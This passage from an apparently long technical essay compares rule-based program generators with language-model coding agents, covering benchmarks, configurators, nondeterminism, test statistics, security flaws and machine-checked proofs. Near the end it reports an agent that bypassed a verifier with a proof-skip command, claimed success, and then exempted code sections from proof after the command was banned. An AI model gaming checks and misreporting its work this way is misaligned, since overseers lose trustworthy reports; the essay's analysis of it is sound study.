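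Such generators also rely on an ordinary C compiler to compile their output, and that compiler may have bugs like those Csmith found. Colaço and colleagues hoped to remove this risk by proving a SCADE generator correct in Coq and joining it to CompCert. Pouzet, Leroy and others had already built Vélus, a prototype that does this for a small core of the language.

### Qualified generators on sale

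Ansys, which sells SCADE, now supplies evidence for qualifying KCG under standards for aircraft, cars, railways and industrial equipment. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Space Software* adds a method for meeting European space standards. To address the remaining risk from the C compiler, Ansys offers a kit that tests a project's compiler on a representative sample of generated code. Similarly, MathWorks offers the *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* for its modelling tool Simulink, with plans, checklists and test cases that customers run and adapt for their own projects. These are vendors' descriptions, so they show what engineers can buy but not how often it works.

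KCG's guarantees depend on restrictions in its language. The generated code allocates all its memory in advance, contains no recursion, and uses only loops whose length is fixed when the code is generated, so the running time has a fixed limit. SCADE users cannot allocate memory while the program runs or handle memory addresses directly. Ansys recommends the language for control, filtering and decision logic, but suggests C or Rust for hardware drivers, interrupt handling and data encoding. A complete system therefore usually includes handwritten code, which engineers must verify in the ordinary way.

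Engineers must also check the model. Ansys provides tools that run a SCADE model on test cases and record which parts the tests exercised, but engineers write the cases from the project's requirements. A mistake in the requirements, as in the Mars Climate Orbiter example, can therefore go unnoticed in both the model and the tests.

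## Language models that write software, 2021 to 2026

Engineers who use SCADE get its guarantees by working in a restricted language, whereas a language model accepts a request in ordinary English and returns code in any common programming language. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists heuristic rules and expert systems among the first attempts at generating code, before language models became the dominant approach.

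### From a request to running code

A language model writes a program one token at a time. Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks for a program that never books a doctor twice at once, and the model has so far produced half of a test for a clash:

```
if new.start < old.end and new.end
```

The next token is probably `>`, because most programs in the training data compare two periods of time that way. Suppose the network gives `>` a probability of 97 percent and `>=` 2 percent. Software that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities would then choose `>=` about once in 50 runs. Either token leads to code that runs once the line ends with `old.start`, but with `>=` the program refuses an appointment that ends at 10:00 if another begins at 10:00. The probabilities also depend on the wording of the request, so `>=` becomes more likely if the receptionist adds that doctors need a break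 between patients.

Most programmers now use models through agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out commands, and it works roughly like this:

1. The software gives the model the request and a list of commands, such as reading a file or running a program.
2. The model's output contains a command, for example to save a file of code.
3. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
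4. The model continues from the longer text. If a test failed, the error message is now part of that text, and the next output usually contains a correction.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output declares the job finished or the user's spending limit runs out.

A test that books one appointment from 9:45 to 10:00 and another from 10:00 to 10:15 would expose the faulty `>=`. If no test covers back-to-back appointments, the fault is still in the program when the cycle ends.

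### What the models made unnecessary

The commercial generators of the 1980s left it to the user to fill in unstated requirements. A language model's training data includes many programs that handle passwords, timeouts and failed connections, so a one-line request for a cash machine program usually returns code that limits wrong password attempts and ends an abandoned session, even though the request mentions neither. Rich and Waters had wanted automatic systems to make reasonable assumptions of this kind.

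The models also don't need a separate set of rules for each field, or specialists like Digital's to maintain them. Barstow was right that programs depend heavily on special knowledge of their field, but a language model learns much of that knowledge in training, from textbooks, manuals and existing programs in fields as different as payroll and oil wells. A user can also paste the manual for a new product into the prompt. This helps less with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the conditions that R1's experts forgot to mention.

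Finally, users can ask for things that no builder foresaw. With a language model, a firm that needed the oil-conservation system Prywes had in mind could request it and start testing it the same day. The wording of a request matters much less than it did for PUP6. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Huynh and Lin, 2025), a survey of the field, centers on users who can get working code whatever their technical background.

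### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation for such reversals in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually do much better. For example, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton described similar outcomes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

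People wrote the rules for PECOS, a program generator, one by one, and the rules covered only a few kinds of small program. Language models improved as companies trained larger networks on more data, without anyone writing rules about sorting or payroll.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not Frederick Brooks, who wrote *No Silver Bullet*) replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved elsewhere. For example, image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. He also objected that using ever more computing is expensive and that chips were no longer improving as fast as they once had.

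His first point applies to code as well. A coding agent depends on compilers and other tools that apply rules people wrote, and it relies heavily on their error messages to correct its programs. But these are general rules about programming languages. The old generators were so costly to maintain because they needed rules about particular fields, such as clinics or power supplies. Sutton's argument therefore explains why companies stopped trying to write down the knowledge of each field, and Brooks's explains why they kept so much hand-written software around the models.

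### From single functions to whole projects

In 2021 OpenAI announced Codex, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained further on public code from GitHub. OpenAI tested it on 164 small problems. Each problem gave the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and a program ran hidden tests on the answer. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. That same year GitHub released Copilot, which used Codex to suggest code as programmers typed.

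More recent tests use entire jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often judges found the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 the figure was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives these results:

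| Model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

The index covers many kinds of remote work besides software, but it measures something close to what the makers of The Last One hoped to offer one day, which was to turn a client's own description into a finished product. The best model still falls short on more than half of the projects.

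Anthropic has also published how much of its own code its model, Claude, writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share in the low single digits in February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, and above 80 percent in May 2026. In October 2026 the company stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that the share had passed 90 percent. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also report this figure.

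These percentages depend on which code Anthropic counts. According to The Decoder, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code in Anthropic's products in the summer of 2026, but managers estimated over 90 percent if scripts and experiments were included. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in January that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. That was a personal estimate, and the company's later figures are lower.

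The amount of code is not a good measure of the work done. Like PUP6, a language model can write a much longer program than a person would. Anthropic's engineers delivered eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder noted that the gain in productivity was unclear.

A better guide is how much of a task people hand over. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that Claude worked on about 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development in some form, mostly in large pieces under close human direction. It led 26 percent in August 2026, up from none in February, meaning it could do most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervised. Anthropic's staff thus handed over typing code well before they handed over deciding what the code should do, roughly the division Frederick Brooks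 drew between accidental and essential work.

Use of these models has spread well beyond the laboratories. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

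Most of this growth replaced code people would have typed. The figures do not show how many firms gave up application generators or low-code tools, which let users build programs mainly from diagrams and forms. Testing whether a model does better than a generator requires giving both the same tasks.

### Templates and models on the same twenty tasks

*A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Eclipse Modeling Framework (EMF), a widely used template generator. EMF's input is a class diagram, which lists the kinds of thing in a program, such as airlines, flights and reservations, along with their properties and the links between them. EMF turns the diagram into Java code that stores all of these and reads and changes the properties.

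EMF cannot write the operations that make the program useful. If the diagram includes an operation that computes an employee's long-service bonus, EMF writes only the operation's first line and a statement that reports an error, because no template covers bonuses. Each of the 20 test tasks included at least four operations, so EMF alone would have finished none of them.

The researchers combined EMF with a language model. The model first split the written requirements into an instruction for each operation. EMF then generated the Java classes and placed each instruction as a comment above the empty operation. The model filled in the operations using a list of what the related classes could do. It then received any compiler errors so that it could correct its code.

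For comparison, the same models wrote whole programs without EMF. They worked from the requirements alone, from the requirements and the class diagram, or from both with a chance to correct compiler errors. Each method produced five programs per task, or 100 in all. The table shows how many of the 100 passed every test:

| Model | Requirements only | With diagram | With diagram and corrections | With EMF |
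|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 54 | 58 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 37 | 54 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 33 | 39 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 45 | 54 | 57 |

The combination did best with every model, leading the best alternative by 3 to 17 programs. He and colleagues credited the templates, which left the model less to do. But in their further tests with DeepSeek, the combined method passed only 32 of 100 when they removed the step that split up the requirements, which is worse than DeepSeek managed from the requirements alone. Removing the list of related operations cut the result to 30. The templates therefore helped only when the model's input was carefully prepared. None of the programs written without EMF had that preparation, so part of the advantage may come from it.

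The templates also led to naming errors. EMF requires the method that reads a true-or-false property X to be called `isX()`, while much other Java code would call it `getX()`. Smaller models sometimes used the wrong name, so fewer of their programs compiled with EMF than without it. With Mistral, 89 of 100 programs compiled with EMF, against 99 when the model worked from the diagram and corrected its errors.

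He and colleagues examined the 145 errors in programs that the two best models wrote with the combined method. Only five were compilation errors. In the largest group, 62 errors, the code left out a requirement. In one program, for example, an airline could publish a flight, but the code never added the flight to the airline's list. Another 18 errors came from distorted requirements, and 18 from unusual cases such as values at the edge of a range. In five more, the code did something nobody had asked for.

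The tasks were small, with at most 483 words of requirements and 11 classes. Models also wrote the test code, and the researchers checked the tests that failed, so a test that wrongly passed could have escaped notice. The results show that templates could help the openly available models from 2025 used in the study. The study did not include agents, so it does not show whether templates would still help an agent that runs its own tests and corrects the errors it finds.

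### Where questions and rules survive

Questionnaires survive where something outside the program determines the questions. Tax-preparation software asks users a series of questions and applies rules that its makers write from tax law. The law already specifies which facts matter, so the makers avoid much of the guessing that took up Fielding's time. Some court websites use similar guided interviews to fill in legal forms. Many programmers still start a project with a short form. Spring Initializr, a web page for Java developers, asks for a version of Java, a build tool and a list of components, and returns an empty project that compiles.

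Configurators for physical products have become more common. In *Creation and validation of systems for product and process configuration*, Frey, May and Lanza (2022) counted 1,636 in a public database of online configurators, up from 1,200 in 2017 and 1,050 in 2015. Many of them also use a second set of rules to turn the customer's choices into a bill of materials, the list of parts the factory needs. Frey and colleagues cite one case with 18,000 rules for bills of materials alone, about the same as the highest rule count for XCON.

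Rule-based generators also suit equipment that lasts for decades. *Software Evolution of Product Families in High-tech Equipment* (Akesson, Pronk and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Thales, a radar maker. Each customer's radar has its own combination of software, and the tools for installing and running that software change several times during the radar's life. Engineers describe each customer's system in small special-purpose languages that mention no particular tool, and a generator produces the installation files. When the tools change, engineers rewrite the generator and run it again for every customer instead of altering each system by hand. The languages were expressive enough to describe an invented meal-delivery system and a confidential industrial one, but Akesson and colleagues did not measure how much work the method saves.

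Firms still have the difficulties with configurators that Digital had with R1. Akesson and colleagues cite a survey of 64 respondents which suggests that firms employ more people after introducing a configurator. Firms also struggle to find programmers to maintain one, and outside programmers do not know the products.

### A chat in front of a configurator

Language models can take over some of this work while the rules stay in place. In a system from Siemens, customers describe what they want and a model translates the description into a configurator's settings. Kogler, Chen and colleagues, in *Configuration Copilot*, presented it in 2024. One of their two examples is a mobile phone with 77 optional or mandatory features. A customer might ask for a basic phone for calls, web browsing and appointments, but no games. The model turns this into four settings:

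```
make_call = true
browsing = true
calendar_entry = true
game = false
```

A constraint solver then combines the settings with the phone's rules and finds a complete valid configuration. The model describes the result to the customer in English.

Kogler and colleagues restricted the model's output to a fixed format. At each step the model ranks the possible next tokens, and a filter takes the highest-ranked one that the format allows. After `game =`, for example, it accepts only the beginning of "true" or "false". The filter guarantees that the solver can read the settings, and the solver guarantees that the phone follows the rules, but neither checks whether the settings match the request. If the model leaves out a requested calendar, the solver may still find a valid phone without one.

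The researchers therefore measured the translation step on 30 requests for the phone and 30 for a metro carriage. They divided the number of settings the model got right by the number that appeared in either its answer or the expected one. A model that missed the calendar in the example above would score 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The best of four models averaged 0.79 for the phone and 0.78 for the carriage, and the worst scored 0.46 and 0.68. These were small models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Some requests had several defensible translations, although the researchers tried to avoid such cases.

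They did not test the English summaries. One of their examples describes a carriage with "space for 160 passengers with 40 red standard seats" and then "standing room for an additional 120 people". The solver's configuration has 40 seats and 120 standing places, 160 in all, but a customer could read the summary as 280. The system also prints the full list of settings, so a careful customer could check the total. If a request is impossible, the system returns to the last configuration that worked and does not suggest alternatives.

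### Models that write the rules

Another approach uses a language model to supply the knowledge for an expert system, which used to be the slowest part of building one. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked models about a topic and then about the related concepts in each answer. A program turned the answers into statements in Prolog, a language that draws conclusions by backward chaining, as MYCIN did:

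```
written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare).
born_in(william_shakespeare, 1564).
```

The method used 31 questions to produce about 900 such facts in two minutes, whereas McDermott had needed months for R1's first rules. The expert now checks the knowledge instead of supplying it.

To see how much checking the facts would need, the researchers took ten random lines on each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. Of the 250 lines, 248 were correct with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 249 with GPT-4.1. Some of the lines were Prolog housekeeping rather than facts, which makes the test easier.

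An automatic comparison of 76 other facts with Wikidata, a public database, at first confirmed only 36, or 47.4 percent. Most of the apparent contradictions were errors in the comparison. For example, a search for Hamlet found the 1948 film instead of the play, so the author did not match. After correcting such errors, the researchers counted 60 of 62 facts as right, or 96.8 percent, leaving out 14 that the database could not settle.

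Famous authors are also an easy subject, because models are trained on so much text about them. The facts had no conditions attached, whereas R1's errors often came from a missing condition. An expert who reads a list of 900 facts can mark the false ones but may not notice which ones are missing. McDermott's experts found gaps only when they saw R1's finished configurations. *NL2GenSym (2025)* describes a method closer to McDermott's. A model turns an English description into production rules for SOAR, a long-standing system for simulating thought. SOAR runs the rules immediately, and the results guide the next version.

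Herud, Heyder and colleagues, in *A Copilot for the Engineering of Product Configuration Knowledge*, tested working rules. Their model translated old Python code into COOM, a language for product configurators. In COOM, a maker of coffee machines could state which grinders are available in which material:

```
combinations ( material type )
allow ( steel (impact_cropping, disc_cropping, cone_cropping) )
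allow ( ceramic (cone_cropping, impact_cropping) )
```

Nine COOM users each checked and corrected six translations based on an industrial product. They took 2 minutes and 21 seconds on average, and 3 minutes and 16 seconds for rules about combinations like this one. Some participants had said that writing such rules from old code normally took about 30 minutes. If so, the model cut the time by almost 90%, but the 30 minutes is a recollection, and the study did not time anyone doing the work by hand. Six of the nine worked for a company involved in developing the system.

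Participants found errors of only a few characters the hardest to notice. If the model had added `disc_cropping` to the ceramic line, the rule would have looked just as sensible, but the maker would have started taking orders for a grinder it does not produce. Participants also warned that people might trust the generated code too much, and Herud and colleagues concluded that somebody must always review it.

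### Models inside a drawing tool

Low-code tools can use a language model for the parts of a program that are hard to draw. *Hybrid Code Generation* (Busch 2026), a dissertation from Dortmund, describes a tool for making simple computer games. The user draws the game's screens and the links between them. An ordinary generator turns the drawing into code and also writes a long prompt that describes the screens and the form the language model's answer must take. The user adds only what the drawing does not express, for example that a door opens once the player has found a key. Busch aims to move the work of writing a good prompt from the user to the tool's builders.

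The model can also be restricted to a template, so that it only chooses among the variations the template allows. This gives up some of the flexibility that made the model attractive, and a request the template does not cover fails much as it would have in 1967.

Busch's tool then tests the finished game with a program that tries different sequences of clicks and builds a diagram of every situation it finds and the moves between them. A person or another program can check the diagram, for instance to make sure that no route leads through the door without the key. If one does, the tool reports it to the model, which rewrites the code. Busch and colleagues also used these diagrams to check a model's conversion of the generator itself to another programming language. They generated the game before and after the conversion, and any difference between the two diagrams meant that the conversion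 had failed. The comparison covers only the actions that the testing program can perform, so it would miss faults that depend on anything else.

### Rules learned from past orders

A company that has built many versions of a product already has examples of correct configurations. Frey and colleagues used such examples to learn the rules that R1's builders had to extract from experts. Their method takes past orders with their bills of materials and looks for the simplest logical expression that predicts whether each part is present. For a family of pumps, one learned rule was that a certain part is present whenever the customer chooses a particular one of the two pump types. The researchers avoided neural networks so that engineers could read and edit the rules and add their own.

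Frey and colleagues tested the learned rules on two pumps that they had kept out of the training data, and the rules got 76.3 percent of the decisions right. The method makes 38 decisions per pump, about parts and assembly steps, so it made about nine mistakes on each. Frey and colleagues attributed the errors to the small number of examples. In simulations with more data, accuracy was usually between 97 and 100 percent, though in one setting it was 75. Even at 98 percent accuracy, a pump with 38 decisions would come out entirely right less than half the time if mistakes are independent.

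Frey and colleagues also used the simulations to estimate how many examples a company would need. For a product with 70 yes-or-no options, which allow about 10²¹ variants, they expected about 339 bills of materials to be enough if each part depended on no more than three options. They extrapolated this figure from simulated products with only five to nine options. The small number is plausible because each part has its own short rule, but a part that depended on ten options would need far more examples.

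The same data can reveal mistakes in existing records. In the pump example, a containment can and a gasket always appear together, so the program would flag a bill that lists only one of them. An engineer then has to find out whether the bill is wrong or the pump is an exception.

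## Which kind of generator is easier to verify

Frey and colleagues avoided neural networks so that engineers could read the rules for their pumps. Readable rules are also a reason to prefer rule-based program generators to language models, but people use "verifiable" for four different properties, and this reason is much stronger for some of them than for others.

### Repeatability

A questionnaire generator gives the same output for the same answers as long as nobody changes its files. A language model often does not, partly because the software running it is usually designed to pick tokens with some randomness. An operator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The operator can also keep the randomness but fix the seed, the number used to generate the random choices, so that every run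 makes the same ones.

Even at temperature zero, commercial models sometimes answer the same request differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change a sum:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1
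```

In the first sum the computer rounds the 0.1 away, because it cannot store such a small digit next to 10^20. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its long sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at quiet and busy hours. Usually this doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter the result.

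The remedy for varying output is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A fixed seed is also needed, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it removes only the randomness of sampling. Thinking Machines Lab made the change for an open model and got identical output from 1,000 runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The method is slower: a user of OpenAI's forum who summarised *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* noted that one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for running language models, so anyone who runs their own model can get repeatable output if they accept the delay. A customer who rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to offer the method and to keep the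 old version of the model available.

A repeatable generator can still be wrong. If the most probable token in the clinic's program is the faulty `>=`, a model at temperature zero will choose it on every run, and every program it writes will refuse back-to-back appointments. With random sampling, some runs would probably produce the correct `>`, and a tester who compared the programs might notice the difference.

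A language model's repeatability is also limited to one exact request, so adding a sentence about interpreters may change unrelated code. When a receptionist changes one answer in the questionnaire, only the statements whose table rows mention that question can change, so testers know which parts to recheck. A clinic that keeps its finished program can avoid the problem until it wants a change. An agent can then edit the existing file instead of writing a new one, and the clinic can compare the two versions line by line.

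### Traceability

People who favour written rules usually do so because somebody can inspect them. Product experts could read PROSE's statements, for example, but nobody can read a language model's weights that way. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs, said that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for today's verification tools.

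Researchers can sometimes recover an explicit algorithm from a network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described software that extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as Python code. His group then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example, and nobody could yet do the same for everything a language model has learned about booking programs.

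An engineer can instead ask the model to label each part of a program with the requirement it serves. The model generates these labels too, so they may be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software and found comments that did not match the code. The engineer can test a label by deleting the lines it covers and checking whether the test for that requirement then fails. This is slower than looking up a table row, but it works on any program.

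The usual objection to the argument from inspection is that large rule bases become opaque too. XCON's maintainers could read any of its 6,200 rules but still found the system increasingly hard to change. A trace shows which rule placed a part, but it may not show that a better rule also matched and was not chosen. Builders can reduce the problem by separating facts from procedure, as PROSE's builders did, or by giving each option its own piece of the program, as in the clinic's questionnaire. Traceability is still the clearest advantage of a rule-based generator, but it is most useful when the rules rarely affect one another.

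### How much a clean test run proves

Testers can build all 60 programs the clinic's questionnaire allows, but they cannot list every request someone might type into a language model, so they have to test a sample. A simple calculation, often called the rule of three, shows how much they can conclude if no test fails.

Suppose that a share p of random test cases would fail. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The calculation finds the failure rate at which a completely clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

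```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
n × p ≈ 3                        because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
p ≈ 3 ÷ n
```

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would give them less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

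*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. A car that failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure, so the test supports the claim with only 63 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles.

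The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so the million miles would have been driven under conditions that no longer exist. Similarly, JHipster's developers tested 12 variants and found no failures. In a random sample, that result would have suggested a failure rate below about 22 percent, but the developers had chosen popular variants, and the real rate was 35.7 percent.

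Testers also have to recognise every failure, and the system must not change. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 630. If the developers then repair the fault, the earlier results apply only to the old version, and testing strictly has to start again. A provider that replaces its language model every few months resets the count for all its customers.

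Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to demonstrate lower failure rates with fewer tests. If two components each fail once in 1,000 cases and fail independently, both fail together once in a million. A team could show this with 6,000 failure-free tests instead of three million. But independence is hard to defend if one language model wrote both components, since both may contain the same misunderstanding. Philipp gives the same warning about an agent that writes both a program and its tests.

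Testers don't need to judge the generator if they test the one program they mean to use. The rule of three then applies to that program's inputs, whether a model, a template or a person wrote the code.

### Security flaws in model-written code

An attacker looks for inputs that make a program fail and needs only one. A program that fails on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, so researchers test security with inputs designed to break the program.

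De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven companies. They had each model write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages, 380,800 programs in total. Each task gave the start of a source file and a description of the function to write, without mentioning security. One set of tests checked whether the program worked, and another ran it on an attack.

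The newest flagship models wrote code that worked but failed the security test in 13 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of single attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code worked 94 percent of the time, so only about two-thirds of its attempts were both working and secure. In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the first flagship tested, but every one still wrote some working code that failed the security test. The study did not include Anthropic's models or any released after August 2026, and current models may do better.

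Nearly all the models shared one flaw, log injection. Suppose a program records each message it receives, for example as `[09:15] Received: hello`. If an attacker sends a message containing a line break followed by `[09:16] Administrator logged in`, the log gains an entry for something that never happened. The program should remove line breaks before writing to the log, but most models' programs did not.

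Newer models also introduced flaws that their predecessors had avoided. When a task asked for a text search, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search. The newest ones let the user supply a regular expression, and an attacker can write one that takes extremely long to match. De Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

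The most useful result for comparing rules with learning concerns digital signatures, which show that data came from the right sender. In Go, 73 percent of the working programs for this task were insecure, mostly because they accepted signatures made with a method the developer had not intended. In Python the figure was 4 percent. The library that Python programs use does not check a signature unless the programmer names the permitted method. Nearly every model named it, so this hand-written rule prevented the mistake across many models.

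Other studies also find high rates, but the rates depend on which tasks the researchers chose:

- *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that attacks in the BaxBench benchmark succeeded against around half of the web applications that worked correctly. In SusVibes, which gives agents tasks from real projects, most working solutions were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability.
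- *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in more than 73 percent of the snippets that seven tools produced. The researchers had built the requests around common vulnerabilities, so this is not a rate for ordinary code.

The number of flaws found also depends on the method of detection. De Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a program that searches for known insecure patterns flagged 18 percent of Copilot's samples, while people who read the same code found the flaw in 74 percent.

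*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) says recent studies consistently find more security problems in model-written code than in comparable human code. It adds that language models have become good at finding unknown flaws, even in programs that experts had already searched, so one model may be able to find many of the flaws in another model's code.

De Moura and colleagues did not test rule-based generators, so their figures cannot show whether a template would do better. A template would put a log injection flaw in every program or in none, depending on whether its author knew about it.

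### Proofs written by models

AutoBayes relied on its template writers for the annotations that guide a theorem prover. Language models can now write such annotations for programs they have just generated.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models could produce a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, which they call vericoding. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust programs; and Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. Nine models tried more than 2,000 tasks in each language, usually with five attempts per task, and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

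| Language | Tasks solved by the best single model | Tasks solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Dafny finds most of a proof automatically and needs only hints. In Lean, the model must write more of the proof, and Verus requires proofs about details such as integer overflow. Most of the solutions were under 100 lines.

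Models have improved quickly since then. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with missing proof hints, rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in 2025. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7 percent in *AxDafny* with a system that repeatedly uses the verifier's messages to repair the model's work.

Proving a whole project is harder, because a change in one file can invalidate proofs in others. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, converted 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. One specification for a bank's records is, in ordinary notation:

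```
for every account number and every ledger:
    if the account does not exist,
    then after the program creates it, its balance is 0
```

Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. The best, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but finished 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. Most of the unproved specifications depended on facts about the whole project, which an agent has to discover and prove first. In a few projects, the agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. Ye and colleagues published their results in August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

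With more time and some supervision, agents have completed large verification projects. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. The result is 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq), most of them proofs that nobody needs to read once Rocq has accepted them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that on another verification project, a general coding agent given a whole statement to prove did better than methods built specially for proving.

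Philipp's agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a language for high-reliability programs, and its verifier accepted all 49,280 proof tasks. For one encryption method, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable program and prove that it would not crash. With the agents, the same job took about six hours of supervision. This single comparison leaves out the agents' running time, but it suggests that the amount of human work that kept proofs out of most software is falling fast.

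### Why nobody has to trust the model

A proof in Lean or Rocq is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. A proof that passes is valid whoever produced it, even if a model guessed or copied it. Leroy relied on the same principle when he let an unproved program choose CompCert's registers and proved correct only the program that checks those choices.

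But the model must not be able to change what the verifier checks. Each of these languages has a command that tells the verifier to accept a statement without proof, which people use as a placeholder in unfinished work. Bursuc and colleagues' software looks for these commands and for attempts to replace the specification with one that is always true. Philipp's agent used such a command when it could not complete some proofs, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited the command, the agent began marking whole sections of code as exempt from proof. Exemptions are sometimes justified, so Philipp still relied on a person to review them.

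SPARK's proofs also depend on an unverified compiler to translate the source code correctly into machine code. They do not cover how long the code takes to run, which can reveal a secret key to an attacker who measures it. Philipp used separate tools to test for such timing leaks.

### A wrong specification defeats the proof

Suppose the clinic asks a language model for a proved booking program and writes one requirement:

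```
1. No practitioner ever has two overlapping bookings.
```

A program that refuses every booking satisfies this, and so does the program with the faulty `>=`. The clinic therefore adds another:

```
2. If the requested time overlaps none of the practitioner's bookings,
   the program accepts the request.
```

The model can no longer prove either of those programs correct. But it could prove a program that responds to a clash by deleting the earlier booking and accepting the new one. To exclude that, the clinic needs a third requirement:

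```
3. A booking stays in the calendar until somebody cancels or moves it.
```

Each addition is obvious once someone has thought of the program that makes it necessary. Like R1's experts, the receptionist would probably recognise a bad result more easily than a gap in the requirements. It helps to have another program search for strange solutions that meet the specification and show them to the receptionist.

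In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much the specification matters by rerunning another group's method for generating verified programs. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on the 164 small problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones did not state what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only properties such as whether the program always stops. Only 1.9 percent referred to a separately defined specification. The method's instructions had not asked for one, so the mistake was treating the 99.1 percent as a measure of correctness.

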